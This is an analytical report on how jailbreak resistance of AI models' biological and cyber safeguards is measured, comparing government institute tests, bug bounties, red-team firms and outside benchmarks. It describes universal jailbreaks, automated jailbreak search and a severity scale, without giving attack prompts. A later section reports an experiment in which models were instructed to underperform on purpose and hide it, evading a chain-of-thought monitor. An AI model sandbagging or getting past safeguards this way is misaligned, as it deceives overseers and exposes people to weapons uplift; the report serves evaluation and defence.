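|---|---|---|
| Two providers' recent models, biological requests | 30 minutes | At least ten times as long |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological requests | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

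The middle row matters most for CBRN tests. A developer can truthfully say that its model withstood hours of expert attack on biology even if other subjects are almost unprotected. AISI does not give separate times for chemical, radiological or nuclear requests, so the five hours may not apply to them.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily have better safeguards either. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's findings, Xander Davies (2025) attributes improvements in safeguards to companies' engineering investment. If he is right, a buyer can't infer much about a model's safeguards from how new or capable it is.

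Measuring the time needed to find a universal jailbreak can also miss simpler failures. The AI Security Institute found that even within one category of misuse, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. A system could take seven hours to break completely and still answer some malicious requests from anyone who asked. An evaluator therefore needs to try a set of plain requests as well as run a timed attack.

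AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, which is plausible. But a novice could copy an attack that an expert has published, which may take almost no effort. Expert hours measure only the effort needed to discover an attack.

AISI does not expect safeguards to keep a dangerous ability out of reach forever, because building a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time. But strong defences on the most capable systems can delay the spread of that ability, giving governments and others time to prepare.

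AISI's list of publications showed no second Trends Report by late November 2026. It did include a February 2026 announcement of an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This complicates the measure, because hours of human work do not capture the full effort when software does the searching. Testers would also need to report how many requests the software sent, what they cost, and how many triggered a warning.

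### Government tests of biological safeguards

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest public account of a government institute testing biological safeguards. It describes a collaboration that began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI had access to prototype safeguards, models with some protections removed, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitor that checks replies. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards, including the system that bans accounts, so that UK AISI could examine the others.

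The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. Some of the faults were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, so a test of the model alone would have missed them.

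For ChatGPT Agent, AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. It began testing on an older model, o3, with earlier safeguards, and the attacks could later be reproduced on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven and would share the updated system for further testing. Patching the known attacks helps, but measuring how long it would take to find another would require a new search.

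For GPT-5, AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's own refusals without making its answers worse. One of them got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the system card. OpenAI added that anyone developing the attack in practice would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account.

Other testers attacked GPT-5 before its release and got different results.

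| Testers | Time spent | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Not given in hours | One jailbreak past every layer |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours in one week | One possible way past the monitor, with much worse answers |
| 19 red teamers with biology doctorates | About 380 hours in ten days | Three reports with practically useful content, which the monitor would have blocked |

The last two groups spent 460 hours of expert work on GPT-5 without finding a high-quality jailbreak of the whole system, but AISI found one. AISI's team combined attack specialists with biosecurity experts and had seen the design of the safeguards, so its success doesn't show that an outsider could easily have done the same. The number of hours spent on testing is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the testers were and what they could see.

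The measured effort depends just as much on how success is defined. The 19 red teamers filed 46 reports, or one for every 8.2 hours of work. Only three of those reports had practically useful content, or one for about every 127 hours. Against the whole system, with the monitor blocking replies, the red teamers obtained no practically useful content in 380 hours.

Switching off account bans let AISI work faster than an attacker would. OpenAI tested the bans separately by sending two days of red-team traffic for ChatGPT Agent through its enforcement process. The process flagged every red teamer active in that period, and staff banned their accounts. However, the red teamers were trying to break the product and may have made little effort to avoid detection.

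Much less is public about CAISI's part. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent and supplied biological questions for testing the agent's safeguards. CAISI also tested GPT-5's safeguards, but the system card does not include the results. The only CAISI findings that OpenAI describes in detail are two security flaws, unrelated to biological weapons, that could have let an attacker take over a user's ChatGPT Agent session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

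Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI, the company under test. AISI referred readers to the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had published. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), reported that the biosecurity work with both companies had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. Beaumont did not say how many came from the work with each company or how serious they were.

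OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 is less informative about biology. It reports that expert red teamers could defeat the model's own refusals with sustained attacks. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked every serious biological jailbreak that those tests had identified and verified. The card does not name the testers or give the hours they spent, so the result can't be compared with the seven hours in the Trends Report.

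According to the same card, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The security vendor Penligent reports that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 up to launch. Neither result shows how long it takes to defeat the biology safeguards, which AISI has usually found to be stronger.

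In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. This checks whether earlier fixes still work, but it doesn't measure how long it takes to find a new jailbreak.

### Public bounties

Some developers pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. These bounties are a second source of evidence about how much effort a jailbreak takes, and they involve many more people than an institute could employ.

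Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two early trials. In the first, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got a prototype to answer ten forbidden CBRN questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. However, the prototype was impractical as a product because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

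Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants first defeated it after five days. By the end of the week, four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The 339 participants who passed at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours in total.

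Nobody broke the prototype, but the two systems could still have been equally strong, even before allowing for differences in the questions and the participants. The rule of three from the calculation of success rates also applies to hours, so no successes in 3,000 hours is compatible with a true rate as high as one per 1,000 hours. If a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours to find on average, 3,000 hours of searching would still find nothing about 44% of the time.

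According to Anthropic, the four successful participants each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. That average leaves out everyone who failed. Together, the 339 participants spent 3,700 hours that week and found one clear universal jailbreak. Including everyone who tried the demonstration, the total was more than 10,000 hours. These totals are closer than the average to the time the whole search took.

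The difference also affects people's incentive to take part. Anthropic calculated that its later bounty for CBRN jailbreaks, worth up to $26,000, would pay a skilled person $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. At one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the average participant would earn about $7 an hour. A good red teamer who expects to fail may reasonably spend the time on something else.

Even a universal jailbreak took work to reuse. After answering seven questions, the successful participants still needed at least three hours for the last one. Their passing answers also tended to contain less detail than those of a model without safeguards, and averaged about 69% of that model's score across the eight questions. Anthropic points out that participants moved on as soon as they passed, so they might have done better with more time.

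The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have patched them. On the other hand, the classifiers it later put into its products were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust.

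OpenAI has run a series of biology bounties with stricter rules. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) repeated the challenge for GPT-5, offering $25,000 for a single prompt and $10,000 to the first team to succeed with several prompts.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and again offered $25,000. The prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering moderation. The programme covered only Codex Desktop, OpenAI's desktop app for its coding agent. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty an ongoing private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July.

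In its July announcement, OpenAI did not name a winner for GPT-5.5 or say how many people had taken part. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the lack of public claims is only weak evidence that nobody succeeded. The higher reward is also inconclusive. OpenAI may have raised it because the challenge was proving difficult or because too few capable people had applied.

Even if OpenAI confirmed that nobody had won, the result would cover only one app and one strict definition of success. An attacker could use several prompts, or settle for three answers out of five. Someone who found a working method might also keep or sell it. Anthropic monitors black markets partly to find out whether jailbreaks sell for more there than its bounty pays.

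An unclaimed bounty could mean that the safeguards are very strong or that few people tried to defeat them. It becomes useful evidence once the developer publishes the number of active participants, their experience and the hours they spent. For example, if skilled participants spent a total of 3,000 hours without success, a buyer could at least estimate an upper limit on how often such people succeed.

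### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Two jailbreaks that took equally long to find can allow very different amounts of harm. In 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale alongside details of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

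| Axis | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? |
| Breadth | How many different harmful tasks does it work on? |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the known method into a working attack? |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker find or obtain the method? |

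The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, then may raise it but not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that helps a model find a famous software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but every scanner detects it today, so the same jailbreak would add no capability.

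The draft covers only cyber misuse and does not propose a CBRN version. In June 2026, GovAI found that there was no agreed way to compare biological safeguards, which also suggests that no common scale was in use for biology then. Anthropic's CBRN bounty partly overlaps with the draft, since it pays more for jailbreaks that are more universal and give better answers.

The four axes would be useful for CBRN tests, but assessors would need new rules for scoring them. They would have to measure capability gain against what libraries and search engines already provide, which is much harder than checking whether a scanner already detects a software flaw. Ease of weaponization would need the most change, because a cyber jailbreak can lead to a running attack on a computer, while someone with accurate biological instructions would still have to obtain materials and do laboratory work.

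The draft rules for discoverability also have a weakness, because a jailbreak can score zero on that axis if a trusted tester keeps it confidential. This makes sense for an attack that took months of specialist work, but if the tester found it in ten minutes, someone else could probably do the same, and confidentiality would offer little protection.

Expert hours mainly inform the discoverability score. AISI's ten-minute attack used a public weakness and would get the highest score, while its seven-hour attack was new and would score lower. Both attacks were universal for biological requests, so they might score about the same for breadth. The times don't measure capability gain, which could have been greater for the second model if it knew more biology.

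## How outside results compare with developers' own tests

The best public comparison is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's system card gives both its own biology results and SecureBio's for Astra and the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of results appear to conflict. Without any filters, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the severe biology prompts in OpenAI's test, but with its safeguards on, it refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thinks a public model should refuse.

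| Test | What was tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal: safe replies to severe biology prompts | Model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Internal: safe replies to dual-use biology prompts | Model alone | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Internal: high-risk biological jailbreaks refused | Model alone | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| SecureBio: restricted prompts refused | Model with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |
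| Internal: harmless biology prompts not refused | Model alone | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: harmless prompts answered | Model with safeguards | 99% | 95.3% |

Both organisations found that Astra withholds more than GPT-5.6 Sol and is slightly stricter with harmless questions. They disagree about how much Astra withholds, mainly because they asked different questions and judged the replies by different rules.

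### OpenAI's tests of the model alone

OpenAI took its severe, dual-use and harmless prompts from red teaming, real use and synthetic data that it had kept out of training. The severe prompts no longer separate OpenAI's newest models, because Astra and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol both scored 99.8% on them. The two models did differ on jailbreaks seeking severe biological content, of which Astra refused 98.2% and GPT-6 Sol 81.3%.

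The jailbreak prompts are a fixed set written by AI attackers, including one that OpenAI calls GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biological prompts, and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says the attackers designed these prompts to beat earlier models, so those models' low scores were expected and do not show how often they refuse in ordinary use.

This kind of selection can create a large gap by itself. Suppose two models each withstand 90% of 1,000 attacks, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 100 attacks that beat the first model, the first model will score 0% on them and the second about 90%, even though they are equally strong. The gap between 5.8% and 97.3% therefore probably exaggerates Astra's improvement.

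Astra's own score is better evidence. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra could not have passed just by learning to recognize the attackers it was trained on. The published margins of error imply that the high-risk set had about 400 prompts, and Astra failed to refuse about 11 of them. Even if all 11 came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra refused more than 94% of that attacker's prompts. A harder test would use prompts designed to beat Astra itself.

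OpenAI's other jailbreak test comes closer to that. The attackers hold a conversation with the model and adjust their approach to its answers. OpenAI reports a worst-case score, in which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts allowed. If the attempts were independent, a model that withstands 99% of them would pass about 90% of the time with ten attempts allowed, but about 37% of the time with 100.

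OpenAI reports that Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those used in its training. The test leaves out the product's filters and account bans, so it measures only how well the model itself resists persistent attackers.

### SecureBio's assessments of OpenAI's models

SecureBio assessed three OpenAI flagships in 2026, and its access changed each time.

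In April, OpenAI switched off GPT-5.5's biological filters for tests by SecureBio, which found that some of the model's refusals still contained useful material. In one part of a protein-design test, the model declined in every run but still earned points because it then discussed an "alternative" that met many of the original task's criteria. In another part, it stated a refusal but kept using its tools, sometimes until it finished the task. Software that searches replies for refusal phrases would have counted these replies as safe.

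SecureBio's scientists also talked with the model at length. It usually withheld practical details and offered high-level direction instead. The scientists thought this would limit its help to novices, but that an experienced person might still benefit from advice on where research tends to get stuck. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability concerns help to novices, so a model can have adequate safeguards by that standard and still help an expert.

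The filters were again off during the pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio concluded that the model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, although it still needed human judgement. SecureBio measured the safeguards only after 26 June, when OpenAI had already released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations. The model refused 66% of the restricted prompts, while the best models on that benchmark refuse more than 90%.

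SecureBio received a normal pre-release version of Astra, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. OpenAI published the safeguard result on the day of release, which is an improvement on the previous round. But OpenAI included only one pair of safeguard figures in the system card and did not specify which of the two safeguarded versions produced them.

Astra's stricter behaviour does not seem to come from a lack of knowledge. It had the highest score SecureBio had recorded on its virology test and scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%), though it scored lower on a test of rare expert knowledge (61.6% against 67.6%). Astra's helpful-only version recovered 83% of the published performance of biological AI tools when rebuilding them from published papers, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks.

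SecureBio's earlier report gave GPT-5.6 Sol 82% on that last test, probably because it covered a different selection of tasks. Anyone comparing that 82% with the 83% in the other document would conclude that nothing had changed.

### Why the figures differ

SecureBio's lower figure must come from differences in the policy, the questions or the grading, not from the layers tested. Filters can block replies that the model would have given, but they cannot make it answer something it has refused, so Astra with safeguards should refuse at least as much as Astra alone.

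OpenAI may have decided to allow some of the requests that Astra answered. SecureBio's 398 restricted prompts include 149 about dual-use research, which SecureBio would allow verified scientists to ask. OpenAI also restricts some dual-use help, such as troubleshooting experiments with respiratory viruses, but it uses its own criteria.

OpenAI's synthetic test prompts probably resemble its training data, even though it didn't train on them. Specialists outside the company wrote SecureBio's prompts by hand, and many are openly worded questions close to the boundary of what a model should refuse. This would also explain why Astra refused more of OpenAI's jailbreaks (97.3%) than of SecureBio's plain requests. A model may recognise a clearly forbidden request, even in disguise, more easily than a borderline one asked openly.

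OpenAI grades a reply on whether it is safe under OpenAI's policy, while SecureBio's judges check whether it contains what the user requested, and they count partial answers. A reply that gives some of the requested information but leaves out the dangerous part could pass OpenAI's test and fail SecureBio's.

Astra answered 17.1% of the restricted prompts, or about 68 of the 398. This rate does not measure how often Astra helps people make weapons, because it combines dual-use research prompts with the most dangerous set. The published figure would be the same if Astra had answered 46% of the dual-use prompts and refused everything in the most dangerous set, or if it had answered 27% of the most dangerous set and none of the dual-use prompts.

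The judges did not check accuracy, so even an answer to one of the most dangerous prompts might be wrong or useless. OpenAI notes that SecureBio, in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the answers varied considerably in how risky they were. The 17.1% figure also does not cover attackers who disguise their requests or keep trying, and they might get more.

Astra refused about seven of SecureBio's 144 harmless prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused one or two. But Astra was better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its Youden's J, which measures this ability, was 0.78 on SecureBio's two sets of prompts, compared with 0.65 for GPT-5.6 Sol. General caution therefore doesn't fully explain Astra's higher refusal rate.

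The type of account can also affect an outside result. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can apply to users who seem to pose a high risk. A tester who sends hundreds of questions about pathogens through an ordinary account could trigger this boundary partway through, and would then be testing a stricter version of the model than a new customer gets.

Two outside tests can disagree more than an outside test and a developer's own. Kimi K2.6 refused almost all of RefusalBench's protein-design prompts but, according to Marshall and colleagues, fewer than 30% of BioTIER's restricted prompts. Kimi may be especially likely to refuse protein-design prompts, or the two teams may have accessed it through services with different filters. Neither team works for Moonshot, Kimi's developer, so developer bias cannot explain the difference.

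### Automated red teaming and the four contracted firms

OpenAI also attacked Astra with its safeguards in place, using other AI systems for much of the work. It replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds, tried systematic variations on known attacks, and ran automated searches for new ones. The attackers could see Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which customers cannot see.

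One measured part of this work used an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 23 years of computing on a single Nvidia A100 chip. This counts only the computing used to run the model under attack, not the attackers' own. The effort was serious, but computing time doesn't measure how many different ideas the attackers tried. It also can't be converted into the expert hours that other testers report, and the system card doesn't divide the total between biology and cyber.

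OpenAI found no material regressions on the old jailbreaks. Earlier cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying result on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning software flaws into working attacks. The new searches found more jailbreaks that got help with such attacks, and OpenAI introduced measures against them. There is no comparable account of what the searches found in biology.

Four private firms, which OpenAI does not name, then looked for jailbreaks with grey-box access, using human experts and automated methods. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

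Under those criteria, a jailbreak must first get the model to do more of what OpenAI's policies prohibit. OpenAI then checks how much the jailbreak weakens the model's abilities, because some attacks get an answer but make that answer much worse. The check has a clear method for cyber, where OpenAI uses a small part of ExploitBench for screening and the full benchmark for judging severity.

OpenAI names no equivalent benchmark for biology. The general criteria could apply to it, but OpenAI does not say what a biological jailbreak had to achieve to qualify, how many hours the firms spent on biology, or whether all four worked on it. The finding of no qualifying jailbreak is therefore reasonable evidence about cyber and much weaker evidence about biological weapons. It also does not rule out lesser jailbreaks that worked on only a few requests.

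### Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2

Claude Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.1, with classifiers added. Anthropic's own tests include multi-turn conversations about biological weapons. The table shows how often the model's replies were safe.

| Where the test ran | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| API | 94% | 73% |
| Claude app | 92% | 89% |

In the API, unsafe replies rose from 6% to 27%. The app's rate barely changed, probably because the app gives the model different instructions, so its figure is an unreliable guide for companies that build on the API. If Anthropic took these measurements without the classifiers, the finished product may be much safer than the 27% rate implies. If the classifiers were running, the increase is more serious.

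This also shows that developers do publish results that make a new model look worse. An outside tester who had tried only the app could easily have missed the change.

In a bounty for Fable 5, participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, while the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short time. These results are compatible because, by the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success still allows for an average of one universal jailbreak about every 330 hours, and AISI's specialists may be much faster than the average participant. AISI's progress does not count as a success when calculating a rate, because it was not a complete universal jailbreak.

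Most of the detail about outside attacks on Fable 5.1 concerns cyber, as with Astra. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Another firm, 10a Labs, ran about 6,700 prompts and also failed. In Anthropic's own automated cyber test, an attacker that could call the model 400 times and go back to try a different path succeeded 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5. The cyber defences therefore held steady between the two versions while biological safety in the API got worse, so results in one area can't be used to judge the other.

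The outside figure for Fable 5.2 is its FORTRESS risk score of 15.60, which mostly reflects subjects other than CBRN weapons. Anthropic's biological results for Fable 5.1 are a poor substitute for results on Fable 5.2, because the API rate changed by 21 percentage points between the two previous versions.

The BioTIER paper gives a better outside comparison for slightly older Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95.0% of the restricted prompts in July 2026, compared with 82.9% for Astra. Part of that difference reflects Anthropic's stricter policy. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, and most of its heavily guarded models answered only 86–89% of the harmless prompts. The gap is smaller on Youden's J, which measures how well a model separates restricted prompts from harmless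 ones. Opus 4.8 scores between 0.81 and 0.84, and Astra scores 0.78.

### Google, Amazon, xAI and Moonshot

Marshall and colleagues report that Google placed both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for CBRN, though Gemini 3 Pro reached an earlier alert threshold. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every human specialist who had taken SecureBio's virology test. Both findings can be right, because Google's critical level concerns more than answering difficult questions. But a buyer who read only Google's classification might underestimate how much the model knows about virology.

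Google later added refusals to its API, which raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on BioTIER's restricted prompts from 45.5% to 73.5%. A document written for a model's release won't include such changes unless the developer keeps it up to date.

**Amazon's** published results are hard to compare with any outside results. Its chemical picture test of Nova 2.0 Lite combines knowledge and refusals in a single score, while Cisco's attacks on the same model covered many kinds of harm. The two tests overlap too little for their results to contradict each other.

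**xAI** uses an outside test as its main public evidence. Its *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes the company's layers of safeguards but takes its refusal figures from LatchBio's test of Grok 4.6. The model refused 59.2% of the tasks that concealed a hazard and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. xAI presents it as the only model to exceed 50% on both. This is a strong result on a difficult test, but the model still failed to refuse the equivalent of about 19 of the 46 hazardous tasks.

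xAI also claims more than its evaluator does. It writes that Grok 4.6 detects and refuses dangerous requests more reliably than any other frontier system tested. LatchBio gives it first place on a measure that combines refusing hazardous tasks with completing routine ones. In the original study by Wintermute and colleagues, one combination of model and software had refused 62% of the hazardous tasks, slightly more than Grok.

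LatchBio reports that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself, whereas other models relied mostly on filters. xAI's figures alone would not show this difference. The version LatchBio tested was also much better than earlier versions of Grok 4.6, so the result may not apply to customers who used the model in its first weeks.

Moonshot announced that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, while FAR.AI found that attacks could get the model to comply with up to 99.4% of harmful requests. These results do not conflict, because Moonshot's claim is about capability and FAR.AI's finding is about refusals. A model with less knowledge of hacking can still reveal whatever biology information it has.

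Some smaller developers test their own models with questions written by an outside group. The *Beam Model Technical Report* ranks Beam second of 13 models, with 64.6% of BioTIER's restricted prompts refused. The developer doesn't choose the questions in such a test, but it still chooses which other models to include. In SecureBio's comparison of 52 models, eight versions of Claude refused more than 90% of these prompts, so Beam would have ranked ninth at best.

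### Do insiders or outsiders find more?

Developers argue that their own teams find more weaknesses because they have more access. The Astra results partly support this. OpenAI, which could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, found new cyber jailbreaks, while the four firms with less access found none that qualified. The GPT-5 results are also consistent with access helping testers, since AISI, the outside team that got past every layer of safeguards, had seen their design.

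However, OpenAI's team had enormous computing power as well as greater access. OpenAI also doesn't state whether its team's jailbreaks would have met the criteria it applied to the firms. To isolate the effect of access, a developer could give two equally skilled teams the same number of hours and let only one see the model's reasoning.

Seeing a model's reasoning may also be less useful than it used to be. OpenAI reports that Astra writes shorter and less informative chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a quiz on dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it does badly on purpose in ordinary tests. But if it did, an insider who reads its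 reasoning can no longer be confident of noticing.

Outside testers have also found problems that developers missed. SecureBio noticed that some of GPT-5.5's refusals contained useful answers, and its repeated tests showed that the model's refusal rate on restricted prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3% within weeks. BioTIER revealed a theme of restricted questions that most models answered every time. AISI found configuration faults in OpenAI's product.

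But readers usually cannot tell whether the developer had missed these things. OpenAI, for instance, may have relaxed GPT-5.5's filters on purpose to stop them from blocking legitimate scientists. The examples show that outside tests reveal things to the public that system cards do not, which is valuable even if the developer already knew.

The two claims mostly concern different kinds of weakness. Access helps testers get past a safeguard because they can use feedback to see which layer to work on. It helps much less in revealing that the developer's policy draws the line between allowed and prohibited content in the wrong place, since testers who write their questions from that policy will tend to miss the same problems the developer missed. Buyers should give most weight to testers with deep access when judging how hard the product is to break, but they need questions from someone who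 did not write the rules to judge whether the rules are sensible.

### What a reader can check

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines how much of a developer's account outsiders can verify. Researchers at Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

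Simula's review found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal software or private methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that the public API does not offer. The other companies' cards had similar problems, though Anthropic gave more information on how its models compared with rivals. By the time Simula published the review, Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide because of a US export control directive, so for a time customers could not have repeated even the simplest test.

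Simula reports that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. A tester who encountered this safeguard through a public account would record a poor answer and might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge. Anyone measuring capability should ask the developer in writing whether such a safeguard is active.

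Simula's researchers also object that the card gives declines in safety little prominence, beneath a reassuring headline. Astra's card has a mild example. In its overview, OpenAI describes Astra as better overall than its predecessor at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. But in biology, unnecessary refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, which OpenAI acknowledges much further down as a slight regression. A scientist choosing a model would need the biology result but could easily stop reading before reaching it.

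Some of Astra's biology figures are easier to check than others, depending on who produced them. SecureBio's own report gives the same two BioTIER results for GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's card, after rounding, which is a good sign that OpenAI reported them faithfully. Approved researchers can also obtain SecureBio's prompts and run them on Astra, though OpenAI may have changed the safeguards since the original test. OpenAI's 97.3% figure is harder to check because it is based on private prompts from private attackers. The four firms' result is harder still to check because readers don't know the firms' names and so cannot ask them what they tried.
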